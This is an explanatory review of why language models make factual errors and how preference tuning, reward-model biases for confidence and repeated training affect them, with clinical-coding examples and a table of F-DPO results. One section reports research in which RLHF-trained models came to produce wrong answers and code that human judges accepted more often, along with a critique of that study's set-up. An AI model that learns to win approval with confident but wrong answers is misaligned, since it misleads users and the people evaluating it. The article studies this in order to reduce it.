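# Reducing factual errors in language model outputs: preference tuning, retrieval, checking and reliability requirements

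## What a factual error is and where errors come from

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, document or instruction, it computes which words are likely to come next and writes them out. The output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. Models have described court cases that never took place and diagnoses that no doctor made, in the same fluent prose as the rest of their output. Developers can train a model further, supply it with documents, check its output against a source, or limit its answers to a fixed list. Each method removes some errors and leaves others, so how well it works depends largely on what counts as an error.

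Suppose a hospital asks a model to write a short summary of a patient's record and give the ICD-10 code for the main diagnosis. ICD-10 is the International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. The record describes a woman with type 2 diabetes who takes metformin. The model describes metformin as a form of insulin, which is false. It gives her average temperature during the stay as 37.1 degrees, which may be true, but the record contains no average. It also gives her code as E11.99, which doesn't exist in ICD-10. The code for type 2 diabetes without complications is E11.9.

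The temperature example comes from a nursing handover system in Taiwan. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a model wrote an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable and eventually displayed the vital signs directly.

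Each of the three faults is a mismatch between the output and something outside it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes this point about the standard classifications of error generally. The metformin sentence does not match the facts about the world, and "factual error" here means any statement that is false about the world, whatever its cause. The temperature does not match the record. A statement is grounded when the documents or data supplied to the model support it, whether or not those sources are true. The code does not match a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed, maintained list of permitted terms or codes, and a code is valid if it is on the list. All three standards apply to single claims, the smallest parts of an output that can be judged true or false by themselves. A ten-sentence summary may contain thirty claims.

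The usual word for all this is "hallucination", but it is imprecise. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition and that the share of papers offering one has fallen since 2021. Early work on summarisation and translation used the word for text unfaithful to its source. Later work extended it to text that is false about the world, and then to text that conflicts with instructions or with itself. Definitions of the subtypes also vary. Early surveys define an "intrinsic" hallucination as one that contradicts the source document. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as one that contradicts the user's prompt, and the *Hallucination Scale* as one that arises from internal inconsistency. Two papers' "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

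### Where the three standards come apart

A sentence is often both ungrounded and false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. Cases where a sentence fails only one of these standards are harder.

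A summary can include a true statement that its source lacks. For example, the summary of the diabetic patient might add that doctors commonly prescribe metformin for her condition, which is correct but not in the record. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails, so this addition would count as a hallucination. Whether it does any harm depends on the reader. It may be welcome in a leaflet for the patient, but it would slightly mislead a doctor who takes the summary as an account of what colleagues wrote down.

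A claim can be fully grounded in its source and still be a factual error. If a record lists a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, and the summary repeats it, comparing the summary with the record will not catch the error. Clinical sources do contain mistakes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites human error rates as high as 20% in medical coding. Models also cannot be relied on to flag false information. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites work in which models wrote detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases.

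Medical codes have a version of the same problem. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, the test for long-term blood sugar, and assigned a diabetes code. The code was a real one, but nothing in the patient's record supported it. Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, calls a nonexistent code a Type I error and a real code for a condition the patient doesn't have a Type II error. A program can rule out Type I errors completely by looking up each code, but catching Type II errors requires a person or a system to read the record.

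*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries with the medical phrases already marked, and asked for each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. Between 14 and 19% of the codes did not exist. Of the codes that did exist, even the best model's were right only 52% of the time. The 52% figure deserves some suspicion, because the answer key came largely from a commercial product sold by the researchers' own company, and a rival system would lose points wherever it split or labelled phrases differently. Counting nonexistent codes requires no answer key. Some codes were borderline. For a blood measurement called MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code in a different vocabulary, LOINC. In most set-ups,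 3 to 5% of the codes were ones that SNOMED had retired, so they would have passed a check against an older copy of the list.

Finally, an output can meet all three standards and still omit information that matters to the patient's care. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of real charts. They flagged missing information 46 times and false or invented information 5 times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised mentioned this. These are counts of comments on a tool that was built on the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and could take in only a few notes at once, so they are not a guide to current rates. In a larger annotation study by Asgari and colleagues, as reported in *AI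 health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians examined 12,999 sentences and also found a higher rate of omission (3.45%) than of hallucination (1.47%). An omission is not a factual error under the definition above, and methods that look for false claims will not find it, because every sentence in the output may be true.

### How a model comes to write something false

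Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each token (a word or a fragment of one) more probable given the tokens before it. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. This value is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half and 4.6 for a token given a probability of one hundredth. Pretraining produces a base model. The later stages are called post-training and include preference tuning, in which developers make the model more likely to give responses that human or automated judges prefer.

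This procedure stores what the training text contained about a person's date of birth as weights that make some dates more probable than others after the words "was born on", not as an entry in a list of facts. For Einstein, the weights strongly favour the correct date. For someone whose birthday never appeared in the text, the model still assigns a probability to every date, because dates usually follow those words, and it will write one of them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work on the intermediate cases, where a correct fact is rare in the training data or appears in inconsistent forms. In these cases, a false continuation can be more probable than the true one.

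The model could also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". A base model generates an abstention like any other continuation, with a probability that roughly reflects its training text.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the standard example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it writes down has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

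### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that grew out of the 2025 preprint. They divide all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. The model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to E.

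Now consider a different task, which they call "is it valid". Half the time a text comes from the training distribution, half the time it is a random pick from E, and the job is to tell which. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. Compute the probability that the model gives to the text, and answer "valid" if it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

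The proof treats two kinds of misclassified text separately. The first kind is errors to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Each has a weight of at most 1/(2|E|) in the classification test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second kind is valid texts below the threshold. Twice their weight in the test is the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model places about the same share of its own output there. Valid texts can make up very little of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors.

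The two subtracted terms are usually small. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. Pretraining tends to shrink δ because, if the model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the cross-entropy. A model with a sizeable δ has therefore not finished training.

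The theorem is consistent with the existence of models that never err. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, checks it against a few of them. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. As a classifier it rejects nearly all valid text, so its misclassification rate is near one half, but its δ is close to 1, which lowers the bound to about zero. A model that only repeats valid statements also makes no errors, and because it classifies perfectly, the bound is again zero. The theorem does constrain models between these two cases, which have learned the general patterns of language but cannot distinguish some true statements from false ones.

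Kalai et al. assume error-free training data and a calibrated model, and both assumptions are idealisations. No real training data are free of errors, but assuming they are lets Kalai et al. show that bad data are not the whole explanation for a model's errors. Real corpora contain misconceptions that a base model will repeat, which should only add to its errors. The calibration assumption restricts where the result applies, because it fairly describes base models but not the models that most people use.

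### Facts that appear once

A model can learn the rules of spelling and apply them to words that were not in its training data, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. For arbitrary facts like these, the *Nature* paper makes the theorem concrete with a lower bound on the error rate that can be estimated from the training data alone. The bound is roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

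The facts a model saw in training help predict its mistakes because they indicate how common unseen facts are. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species sighted only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. A proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that the errors fall on the birthdays that never appeared in training. It constructs a calibrated learner that memorises every fact it has seen, spreads its guesses evenly over the rest, and very nearly attains the bound.

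The bound is approximate because it omits some correction terms. With N training examples and 364 wrong answers per question, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least the once-seen rate minus 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and δ. For 100 million examples, the first two terms total about 2 percentage points, so a once-seen rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18% minus δ, while the learner in the supplement has an error rate of at most 20.1%. For a million examples, they total more than 12 points, which makes the bound weak. The analysis also uses a simple model of the world, in which each fact has a single wording and users ask about people as often as the training data mention them.

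Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so the once-seen rate is close to zero and the bound sets almost no minimum on the error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong, as one would expect given the repetition, though the theorem does not prove that repetition leads to few errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives an earlier form of the result that does not cover prompts or abstention. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the 2023 framework any model that produces statements outside its training data, calibrated or not, will with high probability produce false ones, and that a larger training set does not by itself remove the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for birthdays but wrong for sums, because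 a model that has learned to add can correctly complete an addition it never saw.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between once-seen facts and false statements by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the increase the rule alone would predict, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind current models, trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%, with little change in how well the model recalled facts on request.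 Two GPT-2 models improved by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, but the models were small and the facts tidy, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

The medical codes fit the theory less well. A SNOMED code is a long number with no visible connection to its meaning, so, as with birthdays, models should make up more codes for rare concepts. Born and colleagues found almost no such tendency (a correlation of −0.04), and several of the worst phrases were everyday blood-test abbreviations such as MCH and RDW. However, they measured how often terms appeared in hospital notes, while the theory concerns how often the code appeared next to the term in the training text. The result therefore does not refute the bound, but it does mean that a model has not necessarily learned the code for a term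 that is common in practice.

### Models that suit the task badly

The *Nature* paper's second source of error, after missing facts, is a model that cannot represent the pattern well, or has fitted it badly, even though the data are sufficient. A clear example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so its error rate over the pair is at least one half however much text it trains on.

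Letter counting is a modern example of a task where errors may come from the model rather than its training data. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The question contains the word itself, so answering requires no missing fact, but the models receive the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, then DeepSeek-V3's errors came from the model and not the data.

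Invented publication titles are more puzzling. A book or article tends to be mentioned in many places, such as the writer's web page, a CV and other people's references, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Yet language models are notorious for making up references, some of which have appeared in published work. When asked in 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, three popular models each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor representation, and remark that a database of titles would be more reliable than a neural network. That is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. The once-seen rate gives only a minimum error rate, so a high error rate on repeated facts cannot contradict it, and they do not separately measure how badly the network stores titles.

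None of this makes errors unavoidable. The preprint describes an error-free system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. This system would be of little use for most purposes, and it can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Post-training has moved models some way in that direction. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, reprinted in the preprint, show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely tracked its accuracy, and that the match got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that trains a model to increase a numerical reward. Once a developer stops training a model to match its training text, its error rate depends on what the later training rewards rather than on the bound. Many of the usual tests give more credit for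 a guess than for an abstention.

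## What preference tuning rewards and what it leaves out

A base model may respond to a question with an answer, another question or the rest of a quiz. Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write good responses to sample requests and the model learns to reproduce them token by token, as in pretraining. Preference tuning normally follows, and it only requires someone to say which of two answers is better, rather than write a good one.

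### From a judge's choice to a trained model

The developer gives the model a prompt, x, and collects two responses. A judge (a paid annotator, a user or another language model) picks the winner, y_w, over the loser, y_l. A preference dataset holds many thousands of these choices.

To train on them, developers assume that every response has a numerical reward, r(x, y), and that judges usually, but not always, choose the response with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, makes this exact:

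P(judge prefers y_w to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The formula has no term for truth, so a true statement earns more than a false one only to the extent that judges prefer it. Suppose truth adds 0.5 to the reward and a confident tone adds 1.0. A hedged truth then earns 0.5 and a confident falsehood earns 1.0, so the judges pick the falsehood with probability σ(1.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.62. These judges still value truth, but half as much as tone. When two answers are equally confident, they pick the true one, also with probability 0.62.

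Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the choices in two steps. First, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that scores responses to prompts, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β discourages large departures from the starting model. In the ideal case, each response's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score.

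Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives each answer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a reward lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. A model that used to write a hedged true answer 100 times as often as a confident false one would then write the false one more often. Real training runs move towards this theoretical optimum but stop short of it.

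By the same arithmetic, a confident true answer earns the highest reward, 1.5, so tuning should help where a model can tell true from false. But the model can't tell which date is right for a birthday that never appeared in its training data. A confident guess then earns about 1.0, because the chance of being right adds almost nothing, while "I don't know" earns at most 0.5. Lessons about tone also carry over to new questions much more easily than lessons about one person's birthday.

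Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It treats β times the log of a response's new probability over its old one as the reward. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that the language model can minimise directly:

loss = −log σ(β × margin), where margin = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))

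Here π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the winner. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69, and the loss falls as the margin grows. If the judge chose a false answer, the loss falls as that answer becomes more likely.

### The argument that tuning strengthens false answers

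None of this shows that preference tuning makes models less accurate. That depends on what judges choose, and the usual argument runs as follows:

1. Tuning makes a response more likely if judges prefer it.
2. Judges often cannot check the facts in a response.
3. When they can't, they are swayed by its length, its confidence and whether it agrees with them.
4. So false answers with these qualities can beat true answers without them, and tuning can make such false answers more common.

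In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give an invented example about the capital of Australia. An annotator might prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city, to the bare answer "Canberra". Most annotators could look up a capital in seconds, but longer tasks are harder to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. People had the passage in front of them and earned a bonus for being right. Even before any preference tuning of the model, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. People who had ten minutes to judge a computer program were wrong 31% of the time, and in a pilot study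 they tested each program with an average of only 2.4 simple cases.

### What reward models favour

The claim that surface qualities sway judges is easier to test on reward models than on people, because a researcher can change one feature of a response and see how the score changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard leaderboard.

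The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. Padding doesn't make a correct answer less correct, so a good reward model should pick it over the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance with the short versions but picked the padded correct answers at a high rate, which is the classic length bias. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. The claim that reward models simply favor long answers is therefore out of date, although length can still affect whether a model picks the correct answer.

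The evidence for a preference for confidence has held up better. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five reward models significantly preferred the blunt version of a wrong answer to the hedged one, although the hedged version should score higher. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. The arithmetic is similar to that of the 62% example, except that a reward model applies its preference every time it scores a response.

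The remedy was to take the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on hedged and on blunt answers, and subtract that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the models preferred blunt answers on the questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. The models therefore already had some information about which answers were doubtful, but their general preference for bluntness had been masking it.

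Fein and colleagues also found sycophancy, a preference for responses that agree with the user, but the same correction did little to reduce it. They think this is because sycophancy depends on context, which a single direction in the network's activity does not capture well.

These biases were measured in reward models, not directly in human judges. A reward model learns from choices made by people and other models, after any filtering by the developer, and any of these could have introduced a bias. Whatever its origin, a bias affects the language model in the same way, because training raises the reward model's score.

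### Tuned models do not always invent more

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's preference-tuned version of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, on tasks such as summarisation, where a response should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures count information that was not in the input, so some of it may have been true.

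However, the comparison with GPT-3 combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When OpenAI announced the models, it also reported results for supervised fine-tuning alone. The rate of invented content was 41% for GPT-3, 8% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 17% for InstructGPT, which had both. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.41 respectively. Preference tuning seems to have undone part of the improvement in grounding while nearly doubling the truthfulness score. The models are obsolete, but the result is a good reason not to assume that tuning which reduces one kind of error will also reduce others.

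Chaduvula and colleagues ran a more recent comparison while testing their own method, F-DPO. F-DPO gives each response in a preference pair a label h, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a falsehood. If the chosen response has h = 1 and the rejected one has h = 0, F-DPO swaps them. If both have the same label, it keeps the judge's choice. When, after any swap, the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is not, F-DPO also subtracts a constant, λ = 100, from the margin in the DPO loss. The model must then favour the factual response far more strongly before the loss becomes small.

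The dataset started with about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response, and the final set, which included added synthetic falsehoods, had 45,000 pairs. Standard DPO served as the control. The table gives the hallucination rate, defined here as the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
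| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate of factual errors in five models and lowered it in two, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Those two started with by far the highest error rates and the lowest helpfulness scores, so tuning may have fixed general faults in their responses. F-DPO produced a lower error rate than standard DPO in every model, but Gemma-2-2B's rate was still higher than before tuning.

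Chaduvula and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates the cause better than the table does. They reran standard DPO on five of the models, swapping the misordered pairs and changing nothing else. The swap lowered the rate for all five, for example from 8.0% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8% to 17.6% for Qwen2-7B. Because the algorithm was the same, the difference came from which response the data marked as the winner, which is consistent with the argument.

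The size of these effects is less certain. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning to produce what that grader scores highly. On a sample, its grades did correlate with human ones (r = 0.8). But in one published example, the prompt requested a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, and GPT-4o-mini gave the compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts and gave the refusal 9, so the score doesn't measure only truth. TruthfulQA avoids this problem because it has an answer key. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B chose the correct answer 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts that GPT-4o-mini also graded, standard DPO raised the rate in six of the seven models, mostly by about a percentage point or less, and F-DPO left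 three models slightly worse than before tuning.

The control also differs from ordinary preference tuning in two ways. The models that Chaduvula and colleagues call base models had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures the effect of an extra round. They also balanced the preference pairs by factuality, so their own choices partly determined how many of the preferred responses were true or false.

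### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tried to test the whole argument, with people as the final judges. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs, then applied reinforcement learning to both. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate a person checking it in a hurry.

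After training, people approved of the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the reward model trained on verdicts, the share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The paper presents this as a side effect of a standard training pipeline.

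Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and found that the pipeline was not standard. During reinforcement learning, it cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not tell whether an answer was correct, and the language model could not learn to answer correctly. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

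They then fixed the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2, which could not read texts that long, with Llama 3.1, and made the model reason before answering instead of after. In simulation, the reward and accuracy now both rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had slipped as the reward rose.

When Chandna and colleagues used the shortened stories again with the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or prompts as well as the missing text. The team repaired only one of the three set-ups, leaving the other story reward and the programming task unchanged, and did not rerun the human study.

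Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They argued that real judges have no time to read a long source for every answer, and that a reward model without access to the story imitates this. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They still call the behaviour unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

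The reply reasonably defends the experiment, but it narrows the paper's claim. The paper's human study shows that when a reward cannot detect errors, training can produce wrong answers that more people accept. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary preference tuning, where judges usually see at least the documents the model sees. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their repaired experiment suggests that this incentive matters much less when correct answers are the easier way to get a high score.

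### Does the model lose facts or lose doubt?

If a tuned model gives a false answer, tuning may have damaged what the model learned in pretraining or changed only how it answers.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for where models store facts. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one layer and one token with the activity recorded from the true statement. If the answer moved from "false" towards "true", that location had helped to carry the fact. They repeated this at every layer and token to produce a map. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. These correlations somewhat overstate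 the similarity, because the researchers first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero.

In a second test, Du and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the base model's internal activity, then applied it to the tuned model. It was 81 to 99% accurate, within about four percentage points of a classifier fitted to the tuned model itself. Activity copied from the tuned model back into the base model often did not work, so the tuned model had also developed some new representations of facts, though the old ones still functioned. For simple statements in models of this size, post-training seems to leave most factual knowledge where it was.

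Tuning can change a model's confidence, as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed. Du and colleagues tested whether such changes could come from "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out a model's predictions are. These neurons were nearly the same before and after tuning, and the study did not identify the cause.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The base models gave between 38 and 104 of these answers, and the tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061. Each tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many as its base model. Two annotators checked 500 of the answers and confirmed 98.6% as real errors.

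Part of the increase comes from tuned models being more confident in all their answers, including correct ones. The share of confident answers that are wrong adjusts for this. Calculated from the same counts, that share was about 3 to 4% for the base models, as expected at a confidence of 0.95 or more, and 10 to 26% for the tuned models. A user who trusted every such answer would be wrong roughly three to ten times as often with a tuned model as with the corresponding base model.

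The paper's tables are inconsistent, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. For Qwen3-8B, one table lists 50 confident errors before tuning and 1,768 after, while another lists 92 and 924. In the main table, overall accuracy falls by about 8 to 11 points after tuning, but in an appendix breakdown by dataset, it rises. The paper therefore does not show whether tuning made these models less accurate overall. In every version of the figures, though, confident errors increase by a factor of ten or more.

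Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format, the special markers around a user's message, was responsible. Without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. They conclude that changed weights explain most of the effect, but their counts are less clear, since removing the format eliminated about half of the added errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The format means little to a model before post-training, so errors that appear only with it still result from that training, and they are the ones a chatbot's users would see.

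### How much is due to preference tuning

Comparing a base model with a finished one shows only the combined effect of all post-training stages. The Tülu 3 project published its version of Llama-3.1-8B after every stage, and Huang and colleagues tested each version on the same questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program to check answers instead of relying on a judge's preference. The last column is calculated from their counts and percentages.

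| Stage completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 6.5% of questions | 63 answers | 4.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.2% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 11.6% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 852 | 13.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 25% of the 789 additional confident errors, DPO for 46% and verifiable rewards for 29%. Measured by the share of confident answers that are wrong, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each add a little under 4 percentage points. Preference tuning is responsible for a good part of the overconfidence here, but the training stages before and after it also contributed.

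A second series, which leads from Mistral-7B to a chatbot called Zephyr, is a less reliable guide than the Tülu series because the form of its answers changed. The Tülu answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, but the Mistral model answered in whole sentences after supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary words with several good alternatives then pulled its average token probability below 0.95. At that threshold, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 655 after DPO, which makes DPO appear responsible for nearly all of them. With the threshold at 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

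The amount of preference tuning matters too. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train an already tuned Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. Confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,641 after one pass over the pairs, but reached 2,409 after the eighth. Accuracy fell from about 48% to 43% by the tenth pass.

If a dataset contained the same pair a hundred times, with 62 verdicts for one response and 38 for the other, the DPO loss would be lowest when β times the margin was about 0.5. But most pairs have only one verdict, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and further passes over the data push the model towards certainty even when the judge was guessing.

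Huang and colleagues therefore capped the margin that counts, and set the cap lower for prompts on which the starting model was unsure. After eight passes, this version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than standard DPO. F-DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing factual pairs apart long after standard DPO would have eased off. Chaduvula and colleagues measured how many errors remained, not how confident the model was in them, so F-DPO could in principle leave errors that are fewer but harder to spot.

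### Why asking again stops working

A common way to detect errors without an outside source is to ask a model the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers should vary, and the disagreement serves as a warning. This method relies on the model's uncertainty showing up in its answers, and preference tuning makes it show up less.

Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently answered wrong. Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 72% of the time. The researchers scored detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. Simple agreement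 among ten samples scored 0.54 and 0.52 on the two tuned models' confident answers.

Those last two scores make agreement look worse than it would be in general use. The test included only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and a model will nearly always repeat an answer it gives such a high probability, right or wrong. Agreement can still catch errors when a tuned model is visibly unsure, but after tuning, the model no longer shows uncertainty about many of its errors.

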